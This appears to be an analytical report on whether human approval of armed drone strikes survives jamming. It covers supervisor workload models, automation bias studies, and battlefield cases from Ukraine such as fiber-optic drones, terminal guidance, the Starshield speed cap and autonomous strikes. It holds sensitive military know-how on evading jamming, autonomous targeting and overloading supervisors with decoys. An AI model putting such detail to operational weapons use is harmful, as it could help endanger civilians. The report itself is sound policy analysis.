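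A drone could search the wide view itself and send small, sharp crops of anything that looks like a person. This would avoid sending most of the data, but the supervisor would depend on the software to find the civilians as well as the launcher. If it missed someone, she would not receive a crop showing that person. The software has known weaknesses, including being fooled by decoys, and operators tend to trust its recommendations too readily.

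*Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) tested a related mixture on drone footage of traffic, combining continuous low-quality video with sharp still crops from the original frames. The crops needed only 12 to 26 kilobits per second, which would fit CODE's link, but the video that supplied the context ran at about 800, or 16 times what CODE allowed. With the selection of crops that used less data, an image classifier's confidence was on average slightly lower than with crops from the compressed video. With about twice as much data for crops, it was higher. The pilot covered 60 frames of a single sequence and measured only the classifier's confidence, which can rise even when the answer is wrong. A test for strike approval would have to show the crops to people and count how often they approved the wrong vehicle or missed someone standing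 next to it.

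## How many drones can one person supervise before approval becomes a formality?

The number depends on how often the drones send requests and how long each decision takes. If each drone sends a request every five minutes and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to decide, she can in theory handle twenty drones. The practical limit is lower because requests bunch together, and an intermittent link makes the bunching much worse. After a ten-minute outage, even ten drones can keep her deciding without a break for ten minutes. Experiments suggest that people under that load check the software's proposals less carefully.

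### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can handle effectively. Researchers in human-robot interaction developed the idea in the early 2000s, and the usual formula is

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

The neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can work acceptably when left alone. The interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator spends on it each time it needs attention. While one vehicle works alone, she can attend to *NT*/*IT* others, so the fan-out, which also counts the first vehicle, is *NT*/*IT* + 1. If a drone sends a request every five minutes and each request takes 15 seconds of her time, she can leave it alone for 285 seconds, and the fan-out is 285/15 + 1, or 20.

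The formula assumes that she turns to each drone the moment it needs her. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator, *WT*:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A drone may have to wait because the operator is reorienting herself after switching from another drone, because other drones are ahead of it in the queue, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her attention. If each of the twenty drones waits 15 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from 20 to about 10.

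In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. The prediction still fell by 36 percent when the software acted unless the operator objected. This "on the loop" arrangement would therefore relieve the supervisor of some work, but she would still have to notice when to step in.

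A request for approval can announce itself with a beep, so she is less likely to overlook it. The queue remains. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly 15 seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait as

wait = 15 s × *ρ* / (2 × (1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the share of her time that requests take up.

| Drones | Share of her time taken up | Average wait before she opens a request |
|---|---|---|
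| 10 | 50% | 8 s |
| 15 | 75% | 23 s |
| 18 | 90% | 68 s |
| 19 | 95% | 143 s |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

If an approval expires two minutes after the request, a supervisor with nineteen drones would, on average, not look at the picture until after it had expired. Fifteen drones are manageable on these assumptions. But the supervisor in the valley example took half a minute to decide, and at that pace ten drones would take up all her time.

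### Supervising a hundred robots

The best-known field evidence that one person can supervise a large swarm comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA program that sent robots into mock towns on Army training grounds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

The evidence comes from the program's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two commanders took turns supervising ground robots and small drones through a virtual reality headset. On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones on several shifts. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 percent,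 reached the threshold for overload.

Both commanders had helped to develop the system, so a newly trained officer might have found the work harder. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's visual workload using average values from an older model of a person supervising one aircraft. Judging small pictures to approve strikes would add mostly to visual workload, which is the least reliable part of the estimates.

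The commanders mostly launched parts of a prewritten plan, or ordered an action such as surveying a building and let the software choose the vehicles. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. The software identified each one by looking up its tag number, so nobody had to judge whether a blurred shape was a launcher. The study describes no step in which the commander approved each target. It supports the claim that one person can direct about a hundred robots, but it did not test whether that person could also decide on requests from that many.

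The commanders struggled when they had to deal with vehicles one by one. One reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose the vehicles and had to name them individually in each order. At one such moment, simulated and real drones were mixed, and launching the wrong one could have endangered people in the staging area. Approving strikes requires the same one-by-one attention, and more is at stake.

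Link trouble also added to the workload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, during a shift when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue orders through a faulty system. Although few robots were moving, the commander had a great deal to sort out. On another occasion, the team kept assigning tasks while position reports arrived at least half a minute late, which one commander described as "flying blind."

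Adams said overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time," according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. This matters little when robots are surveying buildings and can carry on alone. But in the ten-drone example, eight or nine requests would arrive during an overload of four minutes and 15 seconds, and many would expire before the supervisor recovered.

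Counting drones per person can also leave out the rest of the team. Other team members at Fort Campbell changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the work into five roles. Its swarm commander set the objectives but did not command the robots directly, and a separate operator turned the plan into orders.

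### Smaller fleets and poorer links

Experiments with fewer vehicles give lower numbers, partly because the operator has more to do. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised fleets of up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, and could take control of any single drone. The pilots kept track of the mission with 5 to 10 drones. With more, they mostly waited for alerts and reacted to them.

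One person can supervise a large fleet when conditions are calm and the drones rarely need her attention, if she can stay alert. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) studied pilots in command working with the drone company Wing and found that their estimated workload never approached overload during ten-minute tasks.

How long a vehicle waits also depends on the kind of help it needs. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested people who remotely helped automated vehicles get past road works. As the number of requests rose, each stopped vehicle waited longer on average. Waits were shortest when the operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory. On this evidence, one person should be able to supervise more drones when approving strikes than when steering remotely, because a yes or no takes less time.

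Few experiments deliberately limit the link. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) reports that higher bandwidth let operators receive the states of more robots at each step, and that delay made their control worse. In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (2012), Nunnally and colleagues compared three levels of bandwidth in a simulated foraging task. Operators did poorly at the lowest level but well at the other two, including the middle level, where they saw a summary of the swarm instead of every robot's details.

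An operator can steer a swarm from a summary because she only needs to know roughly where its center is and how far it has spread. A summary helps much less with approval, because the supervisor can't tell from a summary of ten suspected launchers which of them is a logging truck. The drones can combine several views of one vehicle into one request, but she still has to decide on each vehicle separately.

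### Ten drones after a ten-minute outage

Suppose ten drones each send a request every five minutes, or two a minute in total. The supervisor can decide four a minute, so while the link works she is busy half the time and can spend the rest studying the map or taking a second look.

Jamming then cuts the link for ten minutes. The drones store 20 requests, which all reach her when contact returns. She answers four a minute while two more arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only two a minute, and catching up takes her ten minutes and 40 decisions. With twenty drones, 40 requests would be waiting and new ones would arrive as fast as she could answer them, so she would never catch up.

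Her total workload over the twenty minutes is the same as it would be without jamming, but she does all of it in the second half.

If she answers the oldest requests first, she starts with a picture that is ten minutes old. Each minute of work brings the age of the next picture down by one minute, so she needs eight minutes to reach pictures less than two minutes old. If approvals expire two minutes after the request, her first 32 answers are useless. She would do better to discard the expired requests, which leaves about four. Drones that still have their targets in view can then ask again with new pictures, although that refills part of the queue.

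She could also speed up, but to clear the backlog in two minutes she would have to make 24 decisions, counting the new arrivals, at five seconds each. That is enough time to see a vehicle in the middle of a picture and click, but hardly enough to look for people at the edges or check the map for friendly troops.

A sudden rise in workload may also make people less accurate. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its color. Changes of two or four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but after an increase of eight, accuracy was lower than for a swarm of the same size that had not changed.

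Small decreases in swarm size brought some relief, but participants still tended to rate the work as at least as hard as when the previous clip had shown the same number of drones. Participants in Hunt and colleagues' study watched swarms of different sizes and did not have to approve requests. Still, the results give some reason to release a backlog of requests gradually when the link returns, instead of all at once.

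### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A supervisor may approve an attack on a logging truck because the software labeled it a launcher, or miss a child because the software didn't flag the child.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of experiments, many of them on flying and process control. It found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. It also found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. A force therefore can't expect to solve the problem just by choosing better officers or telling them to be careful.

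The experiment closest to strike approval is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They were then shown one picture again without its mark and had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave random advice, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

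The participants were not trained operators, and they had to rely on their memory of a brief glimpse, whereas a supervisor can keep looking at the picture. But a small picture may not settle her doubts, and then she too has to choose between her own guess and the software's. The participants had also committed to an answer before they heard the robot's. Hiding the software's classification until the supervisor has formed her own opinion is sensible, but this experiment suggests that it won't be enough.

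Deference to software also varies between people. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Those who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. A short course on how the software works could therefore make a new supervisor trust it too much.

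Evidence from a real war is harder to check but more troubling. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of his anonymous sources, an intelligence officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval." The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

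If the officer's account is accurate, he spent longer on each target than the supervisor in the ten-drone example, so time alone can't determine whether an approval is a formality. Fifteen seconds may be enough for a commander who knows the area well, while an officer who knows only the software's verdict on a target could take an hour and still have no grounds for refusing. An approval is a real decision only if the person has enough information to refuse and would do so when the software is wrong.

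### Keeping the decision real

One remedy is to cap the rate of requests. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) models an operator whose performance depends on how busy she is, and adds idle time after tasks to keep her workload near the level where she performs best. For the ten drones, a cap of three requests a minute would leave a quarter of her time free even while she clears a backlog. Raising the match score needed to trigger a request could keep the drones under the cap, but they would miss more launchers.

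The cap also has to account for an enemy who tries to overload the supervisor. If he sets out enough decoys to double the number of requests, ten drones will keep the supervisor as busy as twenty normally would, even without jamming. He can also jam the link while the decoys fill the queue.

Ranking helps her use limited time on the requests that matter most. The software might put a launcher that is preparing to fire above a parked truck, and a new picture above an old one. However, the software that found the targets would then also determine which ones she sees first. If it mistakes a decoy for the most dangerous launcher in the valley, the decoy goes to the top of the list. She should be able to see why a request ranks where it does, and to change the order.

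Adding operators gives each of them more time, and letting them share one queue works better than giving each a separate group of drones. Suppose that twenty drones send four requests a minute at random, and that decisions average 15 seconds but vary widely. Two supervisors with ten drones each would leave a request waiting 15 seconds on average, but if they shared the queue, the average wait would be 5 seconds. (Both figures assume exponentially distributed decision times.)

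*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) uses similar mathematics to calculate how likely it is that self-driving cars merging onto a highway will need more remote supervisors than are free. In their model, the need for supervisors falls by orders of magnitude when cars make room for one another, and Hickert and colleagues conclude that preventing the need for supervision works better than adding supervisors. For armed drones, the equivalent would be to settle more doubts before asking the supervisor, for example by sending a second drone to look from the side.

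Two supervisors also have to share what they know about the valley. In the last OFFSET shift, both commanders ran the swarm together and divided the town. One found the work easier, while the other found it harder because they had to talk more and coordinate near the boundary. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023) note in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* that many questions remain about how several operators should share a pool of small drones. Adding operators also reduces the staff savings that made supervisory control attractive.

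When refusal is the default, an unanswered request counts as refused. Under deferral, the drone already works this way. The supervisor's screen can undo this protection by preselecting "Approve" or by letting her approve a whole page of requests at once. Every drone would still wait for its approval, but nobody would have decided on the individual targets. Even when refusal really is the default, an overloaded supervisor loses targets if she falls behind and can still approve the wrong one if she hurries.

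A force can find out whether its supervisors are hurrying by planting requests it knows are wrong. Airports do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Ten drones produce 120 requests an hour, so if one in twenty were a plant, the supervisor would face six tests an hour and spend about 90 seconds on them in total. In an exercise, the testers could cut the link for ten minutes and compare how many plants the supervisor approved before the outage with how many she approved while clearing the backlog.

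## What has real jamming done to drones that need a link?

Most attack drones that pilots fly by radio in Ukraine fail to hit their targets. Jamming is a major cause, though no published count separates the failures it causes from those caused by distance, terrain and faulty equipment. Cables, relays and satellites have restored the link in some places. Elsewhere, a pilot picks the target and software finishes the attack, and both armies have tested drones that pick targets without human approval. The published accounts don't describe any drone that requested approval, waited through jamming and then received the approval.

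### How many drones fail

The typical attack drone of this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. A former operator writing in War on the Rocks describes it as a small aircraft with four propellers, an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kilograms and a forward camera that sends video to the pilot's goggles. The pilot uses that video to steer the drone into the target, so it needs a continuous video link, which deferral does not require.

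Jakub Jajcay, a drone operator, kept statistics on his team's sorties during six months in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The drone hit the right target and exploded in 43 percent of them. When he included missions the team had turned down because of weather, faults or interference, the share fell to between 20 and 30 percent. He thought the unreliable radio link was the greatest obstacle. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operators.

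A Russian counter-drone unit gave the newspaper Izvestia a higher figure: 90 percent of the FPV drones Ukraine launched around Bakhmut never arrived, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit had an interest in reporting a high number, but it blamed distance and terrain as well as jamming.

These causes are hard to separate because they add to one another, and the pilot sees the picture break up in each case. A drone at the edge of its range receives a weak signal, so even a weak jammer can drown it out. A drone diving toward a trench may lose the signal behind a row of trees just as it comes within range of a jammer.

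None of these estimates covers 2026. Ukraine has published counts of missions and hits for that year, but they don't show how many drones jamming stopped. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) reports that drone operators filed over 3 million reports on strike missions between March and October 1 in Mission Control, the military's system for recording results. In July, the wider system that includes Mission Control was recording more than 6,600 targets hit each day. These figures are a poor guide to the share of missions that hit something, which they would put at roughly half. Artillery crews also report to the system, units were still joining it, and nobody has said whether a drone lost on the way counts as a completed mission.

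### Where the link drops

A drone's link is weakest near the target. Russian vehicles and fighting positions now routinely have short-range jammers, according to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*. When a drone closes from 500 meters to 50, the signal it receives from a jammer on the target becomes 100 times stronger, while the signal from a pilot ten kilometers away barely changes.

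A drone that defers would not have to send its request from so close to the jammer. If it circled two kilometers away, it would receive 1/1,600 of the jamming it would receive at 50 meters. The failure rates of FPV drones therefore probably overstate what these small jammers would do to a request for approval. The same reasoning does not apply to larger jammers. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Carey, cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a kill zone about 25 kilometers deep on each side of the front, and other estimates of 15 to 20 kilometers. Carey writes that jamming routinely cuts operators' links inside this zone.

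It is harder to say how long such a link stays down, which matters a great deal for a drone that can wait. An FPV drone usually crashes or drifts away once its pilot loses contact for more than a few seconds, so the pilot can't find out whether the link would have returned after one minute or thirty.

### Fiber-optic cable

A fiber-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal for an enemy to jam or trace. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

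Controlling a drone through a cable leaves a person with more control than any other response to jamming. The pilot sees live video until impact and can turn the drone away in the last second if a child steps into the road. When the target is within reach of a cable, jamming alone gives an army little reason to settle for sending a person a small still picture and getting back a yes or no.

Fiber-optic drones have a short range, however. Spools of 10 to 20 kilometers were common in 2025, and longer ones weigh more, so the drone can carry less explosive. With 15 kilometers of cable, a crew has to launch from inside the kill zone to hit anything far behind the enemy's front line. Cables also snag and break. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point mentions photographs of treetops littered with old fiber.

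The cable solves the jamming problem but not the shortage of operators. CSIS counts three to six people for one FPV drone to hit one target, and a cable replaces none of them.

### Relays, mesh radios and phone networks

In a mesh network, nearby drones pass on one another's signals, so a drone behind a hill can reach its pilot through a drone above it. Hindustan Times reports that Russia began using mesh networks in 2025 and relied on them more after SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorized Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. The pilot keeps full control as long as every link between drone and pilot works, but the network gets harder to run as it grows. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article in The Straits Times, this is largely why some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years.

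Better radios have also helped, at least on the test range. Ukrinform's *New-generation Ukrainian FPV drones tested at proving ground* reports that Ukraine's defense ministry had eight manufacturers fly new FPV drones. The drones covered up to 25 kilometers and hit targets under several kinds of jamming, and some models completed every task. The ministry gave no hit rate and did not say how strong the jamming was, so the result can't be compared with Jajcay's 43 percent.

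Drones can also use the enemy's mobile networks. In The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), analyst Georgy Trishkin said that Ukrainian drones that lost Starlink near the border switched to other methods, including Russian mobile networks, which they accessed with Russian SIM cards. Russian drones have carried modems for Ukrainian networks. 444's *A mobiltelefon-szolgáltatás korlátozását fontolgatja Ukrajna az orosz drónok miatt* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the chief of Ukraine's general staff said his country might respond by limiting fast 4G and 5G service in certain areas during attacks, without shutting down mobile service completely.

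Such a limit would stop a drone that sends live video, but it might not stop one that sends a single small picture and waits for a short answer, because older and slower phone service can carry the picture and the answer. Russia has gone further and regularly switches mobile internet off altogether, which would stop both kinds of drone.

### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone to the area by radio, finds a target on the video and marks it. Software then compares each new camera frame with the last and keeps the drone pointed at the marked object. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps flying toward the target. Hindustan Times reports that both armies now use the technique routinely.

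The person still chooses the target, so this is a form of advance approval, given very shortly before the strike. But she loses the ability to change her mind. Carey writes that the human contribution often ends hundreds of meters from impact. A drone that locks on at 500 meters and flies at 100 kilometers per hour takes 18 seconds to arrive. In that time a person on foot can walk 27 meters, enough to reach the vehicle from a nearby house.

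The technique fails if jamming starts before the pilot has marked a target, so the software must be able to lock on from beyond the jammer's range. A jammer that reaches 300 meters, for example, can't prevent a lock made at 500 meters. Doubling a jammer's range in open air takes four times the power, which is difficult but possible for a truck to supply.

According to a CSIS study cited in a column on the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel, terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone in the final seconds, raised the success rate of some Ukrainian systems from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would go from using almost seven drones for each hit to fewer than one and a half. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module from $150, claims a two- to fivefold improvement. Some of the gain may come from the software steering better than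 a tired pilot, rather than from overcoming jamming.

Ukraine's defense ministry ran its first large comparison of such modules in September 2026 with Brave1, the government's defense innovation cluster. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometers, lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to score two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

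Two hits in three is a low bar for any single company, because a module that hits half the time would pass half the time. The group result is stronger evidence, since if all seven modules had been that poor, the chance of six or more passing would have been about 6 percent. The test showed that the software can finish an attack without steering commands. But the published conditions don't mention jamming, so the test didn't show that a pilot in a jammed area would have got the drone close enough to hand over control.

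They also leave unclear whether the pilot or the drone's software found the vehicle. The pilot usually marks it, but according to the account, the drone had to "detect and lock onto" it. This makes no difference on a range with one vehicle, but on a road with an ambulance behind the armored car, whichever of them found the target would have chosen what to hit.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year, but gives no starting number. The monthly number of records in Mission Control also rose more than ninefold over the same months, from about 196,000 to 1.8 million. If the ministry took its count of AI-guided strikes from that system, much of the increase could come from better reporting. The use of AI guidance has surely grown, but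 the tenfold figure can't show by how much.

The ministry adds that a human makes the decision to use AI. That could mean the decision to strike or only the decision to switch the function on. RBC-Ukraine's account of the same tests suggests the second meaning, because in it soldiers decide whether to use the function on a given mission. The difference is small for terminal guidance, because marking the target means choosing what to attack. The ministry's statement would be much less reassuring if the drone searched for targets on its own.

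### When the supplier cuts the link

Hills and ground jammers near a drone's pilot don't block a satellite link, which also works hundreds of kilometers behind the front. Ukraine's longer-range drones have relied on Starshield, a military service that SpaceX built on Starlink's technology. According to Trishkin, ordinary Starlink had already stopped working in 2025 on drones flying faster than 160 kilometers per hour, while Starshield kept working on them.

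On the night of October 14, 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began to lose contact above the same speed. The armed forces had received no warning. UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation* (2026) reports that even drones flying at 110 to 120 kilometers per hour lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, and that units canceled missions. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026) cites a defense ministry source who described drops at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometers per hour, depending on the unit and the equipment. The source said the cap hampered interceptors, medium-range strikes, reconnaissance and relays.

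| Date in 2026 | What happened to Starshield |
|---|---|
| October 14 | Contact fails above about 160 km/h |
| October 22 | President Trump says the problem is over |
| October 23 | Ukrainian officials say the restrictions remain |
| October 24 | The defense ministry reports working links above 400 km/h |
| November 12 | President Zelensky says the 161 km/h cap has been back for several days |

The October dates come from The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026), and the last from Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026). Accounts differ on where the cap applies. Zelensky said it covered the entire front line and the occupied territories, while a senior officer quoted in Fakti.bg's *Starshield restrictions lead to Ukrainian drone losses* said it covered only the occupied territories. If the officer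 is right, the cap would take effect just as a strike drone crossed into occupied territory on its way to a target.

Centrum.cz's *Rusové dostali volno díky americkému vypínači* (2026) collects conflicting reports about who ordered the restriction. Reuters first reported that the order came from inside the White House, and Trump denied giving it. Five days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had ordered the restriction himself. Musk has denied responsibility, and Trishkin blames the Pentagon, as the customer for the service. A technical fault looks unlikely, because Axios found that terminals that worked at 180 kilometers per hour in the European Union failed at 161 after crossing into Ukraine.

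The two kinds of failure would affect a deferring drone very differently. At 110 to 120 kilometers per hour, a gap of 10 to 20 seconds leaves a pilot blind for 300 to 670 meters, which can easily lose the aircraft. A drone that flies itself would get its approval up to 20 seconds late, well within the two minutes that approvals stayed valid in the earlier example, so deferral would work as its designers hoped.

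The speed cap is worse than jamming in one respect. Sending a message more slowly helps against noise, but not when the network blocks the terminal. A drone could slow to below the limit, request approval and speed up again, but this would make it an easier target over enemy air defenses. An interceptor can't slow down because the jet-powered drones it chases fly at about 450 kilometers per hour and would escape before it received a reply.

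If drones need human approval over a satellite link before each strike, the link's supplier can block all their attacks by cutting the link, without having to reject any particular target.

### Small swarms with one operator

Ukrainian companies have put several drones under one operator in combat, though the numbers are small. Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes a system called Pasika. According to The Straits Times, FPV drones with Pasika navigate on their own to an area the operator has set and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they receive the order to strike targets the operator has identified. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, says this has worked well against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones launched one at a time.

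Of the systems in these accounts of the war, Pasika comes closest to deferral. Its armed drones fly themselves, wait overhead and attack only when a person tells them to. But the operator finds the target, presumably on video from another drone, and the waiting drones supply the explosive, so nobody has to make the decision from a small picture. The Straits Times doesn't describe what the circling drones do if jamming blocks the order. Their behavior then would show whether they really need it to attack.

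Swarmer, another Ukrainian firm, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attacked it automatically. Firstpost, relaying The Wall Street Journal, describes a mission, probably of the same kind, in which three Ukrainian drones decided together when to strike and attacked without direct human intervention.

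The two descriptions are consistent if the operator chose the target and the software chose when to strike and with which aircraft. The operator would then have approved the attack once at the start, instead of answering a request from each bomber. That may be adequate for a single dugout. With the 25 drones that Swarmer says it has tested, one approval could cover many explosions, and the operator would need to know in advance how the software would distribute them.

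In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute found that Russian systems, like Ukrainian ones, still relied mainly on human operators, despite their makers' claims of full autonomy. The label "swarm" shouldn't be taken to mean more independence than that.

Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate without radio. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different color and a place in the order of attack. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. Because the drones coordinate by sight, jammers can't interfere, but a human supervisor can't take part either. But a drone that loses sight of the one in front may attack out of turn and draw the others after it.

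### Drones with nobody to ask

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone strike aimed at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians, according to the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing aircraft, and flew in with about five others.

Ukrainian air defense commanders first suspected that the drones were flying without an operator because the wrecks had no antennas for communicating with one. Each of two drones that investigators showed to reporters contained a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. The computers' contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of objects the drones would attack, including propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had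 made the computers.

Anyone who examines the wreck can see that the drone had no antenna and so couldn't receive an approval. The evidence for its list of target types is nearly as strong, if the officials read the code correctly. The claim that it had picked out the tanks on this flight is an inference, and Kramer writes only that they were "most likely" the target. One side in the war did all the forensic work, though Kramer also spoke to outside experts.

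On its way to the tanks, the drone failed to clear an apartment building 14 kilometers from the front line, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. A supervisor who had approved the tanks from a small picture would not have prevented this, because she would have judged the target and not the flight path. A pilot with live video might have steered around the building. Requiring approval might not have spared the gas station either. Local air defense officials say Russia has been aiming at pumps and tanks on purpose, so an operator with those orders would presumably have approved the strike.

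The strike is therefore poor evidence that jamming forced anyone to give up human approval, which the Russian crew had made impossible before takeoff. The crew did benefit, because according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, none of the drones gave off any radio traffic, so the city's defenders had no link to jam and no operator to trace. The defenders have since put up roughly 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition.

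There is much less evidence for the other case. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his aircraft had killed Russian soldiers with no human direction. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called Terminator mode. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and treats it as unconfirmed.

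AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video. If so, nobody watched what they attacked. Obozrevatel reported that other drones later found several dead soldiers in the area. That would fit Kokhanovskyy's account, but the area was one of the most heavily shelled on the front, so the men could have died in other ways. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living, but he said his company has not repeated the trial. That may count slightly in his favor, since a salesman would more naturally claim a string of successes.

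Ukraine has acknowledged a later test. Mykhailo Fedorov, defense minister until the summer of 2026, told The New York Times that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in recent months. According to Censor.NET's account of the interview, he also said that no civilians died.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), a legal argument for a treaty, argues that such missions are dangerous because nobody can verify afterward what a jammed drone saw or targeted. This is right about Terminator mode but too strong about Zaporizhzhia, where investigators got a good deal of evidence from the wreckage. They were lucky, though, because the next developer could prevent this by encrypting the drone's computer.

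It is unsettled whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. A CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded true autonomy from launch to impact and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but a few pages later it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The second statement can be true only under a looser definition of autonomy, perhaps one that a drone meets by choosing its own aiming point after people have chosen its destination.

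### The case that nobody has described

These investigations and official statements describe no case in which a drone found a target, requested human approval, held fire through jamming and attacked once approval arrived. This may have happened without being reported, since armies keep the details of their radios secret and a strike on a truck after a five-minute wait would not make news. Each available case covers only part of the exchange, so neither side's published experience can yet answer the question directly.

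| Part of the exchange | Closest case from the war | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The drone finds a target by itself | Zaporizhzhia | The drone had no means of asking, and it hit a wall |
| Armed drones hold fire until a person gives the order | Pasika | The operator had found the target, and nobody reports jamming of the order |
| A short message gets through where video fails | None | The failures on record concern links that pilots used for video and steering |
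| The drone attacks only the chosen target after contact is lost | Terminal guidance | The pilot chose it by live video, seconds before |

The third row is the most serious gap. The drones that have faced real jamming in large numbers are FPV drones, which need live video. Their losses show that video links fail, but not how often a hundred-byte approval would have arrived at the same place and time. An army could find out cheaply by having its drones send and acknowledge short test messages while the pilots fly as usual, and recording how many got through after the video failed.

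In a Modern War Institute article, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett comes closest to describing the whole sequence, using an invented scenario. Jamming cuts a group of drones off from their operators. The drones search the places on their list, and one recognizes an enemy system. It flies back toward the point where it lost contact until the link returns, then reports the system's location so that artillery can fire. The drone never sends a request for permission to attack, and Corbett writes that no single military system yet combines the abilities this drone would need.

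## How many targets are lost by waiting for approval?

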